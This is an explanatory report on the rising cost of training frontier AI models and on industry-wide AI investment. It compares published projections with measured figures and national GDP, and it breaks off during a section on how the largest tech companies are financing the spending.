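Amodei has given earlier dates than any of these writers. In August 2023, according to Meyer, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. The investment firm BOND quotes him in mid-2024 as saying that models then cost about $100 million, that some in training were closer to $1 billion, and that training of $10 billion models could start sometime in 2025. A later prediction is available here only second-hand, from a post on the website of the cryptocurrency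 exchange OKX. According to that post, he expected training runs to cost a few billion dollars each in the following year and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and he expected plans for $100 billion clusters by 2027.

The figures from 2023 and mid-2024 imply that costs grow about tenfold a year, roughly three or four times the measured rates. No public estimate of a training run supports such fast growth, and as of July 2026 the most expensive documented run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei may have been counting more than the final run. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $12 billion. A model could conceivably cost $10 billion in 2026 if that includes most of a company's research for the year, but that cost is much less plausible for a single run.

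By February 2026, Amodei was using such numbers only as an illustration. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he explained how a company can lose money while every one of its models makes a profit, using what he stressed were stylised figures: a model that costs $1 billion to train one year and a successor that costs $10 billion the next.

In the same interview he made a more serious projection for the whole industry. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and would build roughly three times as much each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so he concluded that the total would be "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". For each year's new capacity alone, his figures give $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion in 2029. So 2029 is the safer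 date for "multiple trillions", unless the running cost of older data centres is included.

These are yearly costs, spread over the life of the equipment. At the up-front price of $38 billion per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would require more than $11 trillion of investment in 2029, or about 30% of US GDP that year. Aschenbrenner's estimates of total AI investment are lower, at $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

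Amodei does not expect the tripling to last. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, but that is still far too slow to keep up, and "at some point you run out of money in the economy." After that, he expects developers to spend about as much on each new model as on the last. His projection is for the industry as a whole. Anthropic itself is spending more cautiously because, he said, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company (Fortune, 2026).

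### Why the dates differ by a decade

The table gives the assumptions side by side. Starting costs and growth rates marked "implied" come from working back from the author's results.

| Projection | What it counts | Starting cost | Growth per year | Result | Offered as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier for Epoch AI, faster trend | Chips used up by one run | $3.27 million, 2022 | 3.1 times | $233 billion in 2032 | Naive extrapolation |
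| Cottier, slower trend | Same | $3.27 million, 2022 | 1.6 times | $233 billion in 2047 | Naive extrapolation |
| Cottier, best guess | Same | $380 million, 2025 | 1.6 times | $233 billion in 2040 | Forecast |
| Heim, in Meyer | Hardware for one model | Not given | Not given | US GDP in the mid-2030s | Argument that growth must end |
| Sevilla, in Meyer | Hardware for one run | $40 million, 2023 (implied) | 3.1 times | $140 billion by 2030 | Naive extrapolation |
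| Martens | One model | $100 million, 2023 (implied) | 2.4 to 2.6 times | $60 billion by 2030, nearly $6 trillion by 2035 | Argument that growth must end |
| Korinek | One run | Hundreds of millions, 2024 | 2.8 times | $1 trillion by the end of the decade | Possibility if trends continue |
| Alexander | One model | $100 million, GPT-4 | 30 times per generation | $2 trillion for GPT-7, undated | Possibility if each model attracts funding for the next |
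| Aschenbrenner | Whole cluster | $500 million, 2022 | 2.6 times (implied) | Over $1 trillion in about 2030 | Forecast |
| Amodei, 2023 to mid-2024 | One model | $100 million, 2024 | About 10 times (implied) | $10 billion in about 2025 | Forecast |
| Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | Industry, per year | 10 to 15 gigawatts, 2026 | 3 times | Multiple trillions in 2028 or 2029 | Forecast, with a later ceiling |

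Much of the disagreement disappears when the projections are compared by when they reach $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner projects a cluster costing that much in about 2030. If the other projections continue at their own growth rates, a single training run would cost $1 trillion in 2032 under Sevilla's projection, in 2033 under Cottier's faster trend and in early 2034 under Martens's projection. It would reach that cost in 2042 under Cottier's best guess and in 2050 under his slower trend.

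Aschenbrenner's and Martens's projections are three or four years apart because they count different costs. Their growth rates are almost the same, but at the end of 2023 the cluster in Aschenbrenner's calculation costs nearly 20 times as much as the model in Martens's, and costs take a little over three years to grow by that factor. The longer gap, between the early 2030s and 2042, comes from different growth rates. If the $380 million in Cottier's best guess grew by a factor of 3.1 a year instead of 1.6, a run would cost $1 trillion in 2032, ten years sooner.

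The earliest projected dates require the cost of the most expensive run to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2030. If that cost is between $1 billion and $5 billion in mid-2026, it would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 to 4.6 each year. The highest documented cost has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4. If that is the true rate, and the most expensive run in mid-2026 cost about $400 million, the cost would reach $1 trillion in late 2037.

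## What became of the forecast that one model would cost the US GDP by 2026?

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated that by June 2026 training the largest AI model would cost more than the United States produces in a year. That date has passed, and no training run of 2026 plausibly cost even a thousandth of that amount. The date was wrong because the growth rate behind it was far too high. Lohn and Musser expected it to be wrong, since they had extended the trend to show that it could not last. Their predictions about what would happen after the trend broke are a harder test of their report.

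### The trend they extended

The growth rate came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, often called "AI and Compute", a title Lohn and Musser later reused. OpenAI's researchers estimated how many operations it took to train well-known AI systems. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network, trained for less than a week on two graphics cards. Five years later, AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute. Over that period compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled only about every two years.

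Such fast growth was possible because developers had been spending so little. Until 2014, most large results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 they used ten to a hundred. Then researchers found ways to use many more chips at once. Even in 2018, OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but warned against being confident that this would happen soon, because the world was spending $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

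Less than two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser made the same argument in more detail and gave dates for when this would happen.

### From $450 to the whole economy

Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a computer doing 10^15 operations per second completes in a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A TPU running at its full advertised speed would take 57 hours to do this much work, which cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or about $1.65 million at that rate. They thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth, since no chip runs at full speed for a whole training run, but they used the lower price to avoid exaggerating.

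They took their starting point from the trend line, which was already above GPT-3. On the day GPT-3 came out, the line stood at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days. By the end of 2021 it had reached just over one million, at a cost of more than $450 million. If the cost then doubled every 3.4 months, it would pass these amounts:

- $3.5 billion, the price of the National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory, in October 2022
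- $13.25 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023
- a year of the Apollo programme, whose cost they appear to overstate, in October 2024
- US GDP in June 2026.

The 2026 date is easy to check. The forecast was based on US GDP growing 3% a year from its 2019 level, which makes it roughly $26 trillion in mid-2026. That is about 58,000 times $450 million, or nearly 16 doublings. At 3.4 months each, 16 doublings take about four and a half years.

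This assumes that computing never gets cheaper, which was a more reasonable assumption in 2022 because Amazon had not cut its cloud GPU prices since at least 2017. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years instead, the cost would reach US GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. The delay is short because the trend doubles training compute three and a half times a year, while even the faster fall in prices offsets only half a doubling a year.

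Lohn and Musser also asked whether there would be enough chips, regardless of budget. From Nvidia's sales and market share, they estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. Chips last about three years, so roughly 105 million would be in service at any time. If each sustained 163 trillion operations a second, a speed that Nvidia's researchers had reached in practice, together they would complete about 19 billion petaFLOPS-days in three years. The trend line reaches that level in December 2025, when training a single model would have required every AI chip in every data centre to run continuously for three years.

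They suspected that 35 million was much too high, but even a tenfold error in that supply estimate would move the deadline by only about a year.

### How far below the trend real models fell

To compare the trend with real models, it has to be converted into FLOP. One million petaFLOPS-days at the end of 2021 is 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. The 54 months from then to the end of June 2026 contain 54 / 3.4 = 15.9 doublings, which multiply the total by about 60,000:

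8.64 × 10^25 × 60,000 ≈ 5 × 10^30 FLOP

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is one ten-thousandth of what the trend required.

*Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), an article in the Italian magazine Internazionale, gives a newer and higher estimate of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. This is plausible given the hardware. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), the run lasted 90 to 120 days. If each of 100,000 chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 35% of it, they complete between 7 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Astra narrows the gap with the trend's mid-2026 value to about 5,000-fold, but the trend had risen further by the time OpenAI released the model.

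The table compares five models with the trend at the time of their release. The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Trend at that date (FLOP) | Times below trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 80 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^29 | 400 |
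| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^29 | 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | 8 × 10^30 | 8,000 |

Most of these figures are rough, because developers no longer publish them. When it can, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. Otherwise it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the midpoints of its own ranges for the cluster and the length of the run suggest about 2.3 × 10^26 at 35% utilisation. These two estimates differ by a factor of about 3.6, which hardly matters when the trend is off by a factor of thousands.

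The 3.4-month doubling had probably ended before Lohn and Musser wrote. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, and GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much by Lohn and Musser's count. The record for compute had therefore only doubled in about two and a half years, while at the trend's rate it would have doubled nine times. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so this comparison exaggerates the slowdown. Still, compute doubled only about every five months from AlexNet to GPT-3, and it is hard to see why they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until then.

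The forecast was wrong mainly because of its growth rate. It started from the trend line instead of GPT-3's cost of $1.65 million, but this made little difference. With the same doubling time, a forecast starting from GPT-3 would have had the cost reach US GDP in early 2027. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the cost, again starting from GPT-3, reaches US GDP in late 2030 if computing never gets cheaper, and in 2033 if the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years.

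### Was it a bad forecast?

Lohn and Musser did not offer the US GDP figure as a forecast of what a model would cost in June 2026, and it would have been a very poor one. They called spending that much on one model "highly unlikely" and concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not broken already. GPT-4 came out fourteen months after their paper and used about one-eightieth of the compute that the trend required. They were right that the trend would break, but the prediction was not risky, because their own evidence suggested that the break had begun.

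Their report also contains a much better forecast, which gets less attention. They used OpenAI's scaling laws to estimate how much compute particular models would need, rather than extending the trend. They calculated that training a GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP) and cost about $200 million. The compute figure was within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4.

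They did the same calculation for a model with 100 trillion parameters. Training it would take 83,000 GPUs a year, or roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and cost more than $2 billion. They considered this a very high price, but one a nation-state could pay. Three years later a private company, xAI, used slightly more compute than they had estimated to train Grok-3. These results were partly luck, because the largest models have trillions of parameters rather than 100 trillion, and developers have spent the compute differently. But the method started from what a developer might want to build, so its estimates could not keep growing indefinitely as the trend line did.

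Lohn and Musser also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the whole search for the Higgs boson, which cost $13.25 billion. So far no public estimate comes close to that. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, less than 4% of the cost of the search. At 35% utilisation the figure would be $800 million, but Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours implies that the chips ran at well over half their peak speed. For GPT-6 Astra, Infobae gives an unattributed estimate of $500 million to $1 billion, which is roughly what 100,000 chips would cost for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Even at $5 billion, the top of the plausible range for a run in 2026, a model would cost less than half as much as the search for the Higgs boson.

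The comparison changes if one counts the price of the equipment. Infobae estimates that the 400,000 chips that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI to use for its next model would need about 1.2 gigawatts. At that rate, the 100,000 used for Astra would need about 0.3 gigawatts, and a data centre of that size costs about $11 billion at the typical $38 billion per gigawatt. That is nearly as much as finding the Higgs boson cost, and it may be the fairer comparison, because finding the Higgs boson also required building a very expensive machine. However, Lohn and Musser counted the rental price of the compute, and on that basis they have been right for almost five years.

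### They expected developers to turn away from compute

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would replace the trend. They expected the largest models' compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to depend far more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular tasks. Their main example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which had trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs. They advised governments to concentrate on training and attracting researchers rather than on outspending rivals on computing power.

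One reason for this view was that the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Developers have to split each model across many chips, which lose time passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser called this arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted whether models like GPT-3 could be split much further. Engineers have evidently found ways to manage the communication between chips since then. The largest model Lohn and Musser discussed, Megatron-Turing NLG, had used 4,480 GPUs, while Greg Brockman has described Astra as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

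Developers also kept using the brute-force approach. Fivefold growth a year is slower than the old trend, but it has made the largest known training runs more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3's. In 2026 Sasha Luccioni, chief scientist of the consultancy Sustainable AI Group, still described the way companies train generative models as "brute force", according to Internazionale. Specialised models have not replaced general ones at the frontier either.

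The evidence for a turn towards efficiency in 2025 is better. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and the compute used in the largest publicly known training run only about doubled between Grok-3 in February 2025 and Astra in September 2026. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. Some researchers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. This fits Lohn and Musser's claim that algorithms would come to matter more.

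Better algorithms did not save OpenAI money. The company's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, even though the final run got smaller. Lohn and Musser treated algorithms and compute largely as alternatives, but finding better algorithms has taken enormous amounts of compute, so a government that followed their advice might have bought too few chips.

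### Slower growth, higher bills

The price of compute also fell further than Lohn and Musser expected. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about $85 per petaFLOPS-day, compared with Lohn and Musser's $450. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold, while the cost rose about 100-fold, from $4.6 million to $490 million. The cost therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the more than tenfold annual growth that the old trend required at constant prices.

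A hundredfold increase in five years is still enormous, and company budgets have risen even faster than the cost of single training runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Lohn and Musser's calculation could not have ruled this out, because it showed only that costs could not keep growing more than tenfold a year. They could still double or triple every year for a long time. Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, but anyone who took their calculation in 2022 as a sign that AI spending was close to its peak would have been badly wrong.

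## How large is AI spending now beside national economies?

Any plausible training run in 2026 costs less than 0.02% of US GDP, while the AI industry's total investment for the year is around 3%. The table compares three levels of spending with US GDP ($33.0 trillion, the annual rate in the third quarter of 2026) and world GDP (about $110 trillion). The country figures are World Bank estimates for 2024, and most of these economies have grown since.

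| Spending in 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Economy of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | $1 billion to $5 billion | 0.003% to 0.015% | 0.001% to 0.005% | Samoa ($1 billion) to Liberia ($5 billion) |
| OpenAI's compute for the year | About $50 billion | 0.15% | 0.05% | Jordan ($53 billion) |
| Capex of five US companies | About $800 billion | 2.4% | 0.7% | Between Belgium ($670 billion) and Switzerland ($940 billion) |
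| AI investment worldwide | About $1 trillion | 3% | 0.9% | Slightly above Switzerland |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. When OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, the rent goes into OpenAI's compute bill, while Oracle's purchase of the chips goes into industry capex.

### What one developer pays

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its $16 billion cloud bill for 2025. Brockman gave that estimate in court in May 2026 and said that computing had cost the company about $30 million in 2017, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. The bill has therefore grown nearly 1,700-fold in nine years, multiplying by about 2.3 each year, almost the same rate that Cottier and colleagues measured for single training runs. OpenAI's spending surged in the second half of 2026,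 according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), so the final total for the year may be above $50 billion.

Anthropic spends less than OpenAI, but its spending is growing faster, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be almost $29 billion, a little under 0.1% of US GDP.

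Both companies have promised to spend much more. Anthropic's amended filing for a stock market listing disclosed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is about what Poland produces in a year, but Anthropic will pay it over many years. Only about $70 billion, or 0.2% of US GDP, is due within twelve months. Anthropic could spend more than that over the period, since it has also been buying computing at short notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, or about 0.3% of today's US GDP, once the suppliers have delivered everything.

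OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend around $600 billion on compute through 2030. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July plan implies much slower growth than OpenAI has had so far. If it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, starts at $50 billion and grows at a steady rate, spending increases 1.6-fold a year, about half the current rate, and reaches roughly $370 billion in 2030. That amount, which covers all of OpenAI's computing, would be 0.9% of US output if the US economy grows 5% a year.

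A training run that cost $1 trillion in 2030 would therefore exceed what OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing over five years. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster is closer to OpenAI's plan, because his figure is the price of the equipment and OpenAI mostly rents. At Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, $370 billion would rent about 24 to 37 gigawatts, which would cost between $0.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion to build. A trillion-dollar cluster would take most or all of that capacity, leaving little or nothing for OpenAI's customers.

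### What the industry invests

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most of the industry's investment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) combines figures from the five companies' filings. They invested $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, before the boom began, then $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, the forecast for the year was $755 billion. Their spending was equivalent to 3.3% of all private fixed investment in the United States in 2022, and on that forecast it will be nearly 14% in 2026.

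Later results point to a slightly higher total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is a rate of $840 billion a year, even without Oracle. The four companies' guidance for 2026 has risen from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion. This is a few billion less than in July because Microsoft expects some capacity from outside suppliers to arrive late. Adding Wachter and Wachter's figure of $65 billion for Oracle, the five companies would spend between $785 billion and $805 billion.

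Forecasts for 2027 range from about $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, mainly because they count different companies. The lowest comes from the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the highest published figure, a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that includes four Chinese companies. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) has the widest coverage, estimating AI investment by public and private companies around the world. It gives its 2027 forecast only as 1.3% of world GDP, which would be about $1.5 trillion if the world economy grows 5%.

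| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Hyperscalers | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720 billion to $740 billion | About $1 trillion |
| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
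| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | About $1 trillion | About $1.5 trillion (implied) |

The 2027 figures are less reliable than those for 2026. None of the five companies had given formal guidance when Wachter and Wachter wrote, so the pair worked from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets. Their $285 billion forecast for Amazon depends partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. If either developer cut back, the industry forecast would have to come down too. By October, Amazon had told investors that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet had said that its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion in 2027 is likely unless the industry decides to slow down.

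Goldman Sachs expects growth in AI investment to slow in 2028. It forecasts that AI investment in the United States will rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027, but only to 2.8% in 2028. If GDP grows 5% a year, that means investment will rise by almost half in 2027 and by a little under a fifth in 2028. Amodei expects the industry to build about three times as much capacity each year over the same period. They cannot both be right about 2028, because chip prices do not fall nearly fast enough to explain the difference.

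### Why the US share is 1.8%, 2.4% or 3%

All three percentages are defensible figures for 2026. The highest comes from Epoch AI, which divides roughly $1 trillion of worldwide AI capital spending by US GDP. This shows the scale of the spending, but much of the money goes into buildings and equipment outside the US.

Wachter and Wachter get 2.4% by dividing the five companies' capital spending by US GDP. They warn that the ratio is approximate because the companies report worldwide spending. They also projected a 2026 GDP of $31.5 trillion, which the US economy had already reached by the end of 2025. If GDP is $33.0 trillion instead, their $755 billion is 2.3% of it, but the companies have since raised their spending guidance, which brings the share back to about 2.4%.

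This measure also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's capex on warehouses and its delivery network. According to Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, or about 65%. But the five-company total leaves out xAI and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave. CoreWeave and three similar firms spent about $38 billion in 2025, which would have added 10% to the total.

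Goldman Sachs tries to correct for all of this. It starts from the $794 billion that analysts expect US hyperscalers to spend in 2026 and subtracts what these companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the increase since then is for AI. If the 2022 amount was about $155 billion, as in the five-company series, about $640 billion remains. Goldman Sachs then adds spending by other companies in the United States and abroad, for a total of about $1 trillion. Finally, it uses the locations of announced projects to estimate that $581 billion of this, or 1.8% of US GDP, is invested in the United States.

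The location step matters most, since it removes more than $400 billion. It relies on announcements rather than measured spending. Goldman Sachs acknowledges that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, but it got similar totals from two other methods, one based on the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out and the other on government statistics and trade data.

Epoch AI measures data-centre investment inside the United States by adding up business spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, spending on data-centre construction, and an estimate for networking equipment. The first two come from official statistics, so Epoch AI does not need to guess where companies spend their money. But some of the extra computers may have nothing to do with data centres.

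Even an accurate figure for US investment would overstate how much AI adds to US output, because many of the chips come from abroad. When a company in Texas installs $1 billion of servers made in Taiwan, US investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP does not change. The 1.8% therefore measures how much American and foreign investors put into AI equipment and buildings in the country, which makes it a good guide to the financial burden but not to US production.

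AI's supply chain and customers are spread around the world, so the most consistent ratio is worldwide AI investment to world GDP. Goldman Sachs puts that ratio at 0.9% for 2026 and Epoch AI at almost 1%.

### Railways, telecoms, Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The closest recent precedent is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time. Wachter and Wachter put its peak at about 1.5% of US GDP and, using a figure of 2.4% for AI investment, conclude that AI will pass that peak "by a wide margin" in 2026. Goldman Sachs' figure of 1.8% is a fairer comparison because it covers only AI and only the United States, and it is only slightly above the telecom peak.

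Economic historians estimate that British railway investment was around 7% of national output in 1847, at the height of the Railway Mania. The same share of today's US economy would be $2.3 trillion a year, four times Goldman Sachs's estimate of US AI investment in 2026. Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier widely useful technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP, but doesn't name the technologies. Its forecast for AI investment in 2028 is near the bottom of that range.

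AI investment looks ordinary in these comparisons, but railway companies bought assets that lasted for decades. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which the company says generally have useful lives of six years. An economy that spent 2% of GDP on AI every year would soon spend much of the money replacing old chips, so it would accumulate less lasting capital than one that spent 2% on railways.

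Apollo and the Manhattan Project are better comparisons for a single training run, because each was one project with one aim. Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that each took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Apollo peaked at 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, when it cost about $3 billion out of federal outlays of roughly $135 billion, and GDP was around $800 billion. The Manhattan Project peaked at only 1% of federal spending, but the wartime government was more than twice as large relative to the economy, so the project's share of GDP was about the same.

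Lohn and Musser's timeline contains an error, probably because they confused the two shares. Their trend line reaches the cost of a year of Apollo in October 2024, at about $460 billion, or nearly 2% of US GDP on their assumptions. At 0.4% of GDP, a year of Apollo would have cost about $100 billion, which the line passes seven or eight months earlier.

A training run that used the same share of today's US economy as the Apollo program did in 1966 would cost about $130 billion. The largest runs of 2026 plausibly cost $1 billion to $5 billion. If their cost multiplies by 2.4 each year and the economy grows 5% a year, a run will reach Apollo's share in four to six years.

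The AI industry as a whole has already outspent both the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project. Stine put Apollo's total cost over 14 years at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $150 billion today. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $34 billion today, which is less than OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

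### A trillion-dollar industry and a billion-dollar run

Annual AI investment is now as large as the output of a mid-sized national economy, and a single training run costs between 0.1% and 0.5% of that investment. This compares the cost of using equipment with the cost of buying it, but the share is still small when both are purchase costs. The chips used for GPT-6 Astra would fill a data centre costing about $11 billion, or roughly 1% of a year's AI investment. Even if every company in the world had pooled its 2026 AI budget to build one cluster, it would have cost only 3% of US GDP.

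A training run can grow faster than the industry for some years by using a larger share of its computing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's. Epoch AI calculates that to keep theirs growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, even with chips getting cheaper. If capital spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of US GDP.

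Industry spending is likely to reach an economic limit well before the cost of a single training run does. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If worldwide AI investment grew that fast from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach 10% of US GDP in about two and a half years. A single run that costs $1 billion to $5 billion today would take five to ten years to reach the same share if its cost grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year.

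## Can the companies pay for it?

The industry's largest investors can probably finance one more year of doubling AI spending, or two more years of 70% growth. In 2026 their capital spending overtook the cash their businesses bring in, so further growth in spending depends on lenders, new shareholders and customers' contracts. After that, revenue from AI would have to pay for it, and that revenue is growing very fast from a small base.

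### Operating cash no longer covers the spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta first paid for AI with cash from their advertising, shopping and software businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, these four companies and Oracle took in $542.9 billion in cash from operations, 29% more than a year earlier, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) fell from $143.5 billion to minus $14 billion over the same period. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* summarises these figures from a Reuters analysis.

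Epoch AI had expected the companies' capital spending to catch up with their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Company filings up to early that year showed spending growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. But at Alphabet and Meta, spending exceeded cash flow earlier than their own trends implied.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When it would reach zero on Epoch AI's trend | Share price after the results |
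|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 | Down about 7% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 | Down nearly 13% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | Down 7% |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | Almost unchanged |

Alphabet's quarter looks worse than it was because, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, the company paid a $5.2 billion EU fine and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Without the fine, its free cash flow would have been minus $3.9 billion. Amazon's shortfall is part of a longer decline. Its twelve-month free cash flow fell from about $26 billion in early 2025 to $1.2 billion a year later, and to minus $42 billion by September 2026.

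The four companies lost a combined market value of almost $900 billion after reporting their results, according to a Financial Times article relayed by Finance.ua. Investors were worried about the AI bill and about weakness in the businesses that pay for it. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, a Bloomberg report (Love and Soper, 2026), describes that weakness. Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2%. Google also earns less from searches in its AI Mode than from ordinary ones, so some of its AI spending is hurting the business that funds it.

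None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). All five also remain profitable, because a new data centre reduces profit only gradually, as it depreciates. But they have already made the easiest saving by cutting share buybacks 83%, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Ending all buybacks and dividends would have freed only another $51 billion, less than a tenth of their capital spending.

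### Borrowing and leasing

Companies usually turn next to the bond market. The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. JPMorgan's strategists estimate that all companies borrowing this way for AI raised $368 billion worldwide in 2026 and will raise $450 billion in 2027, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

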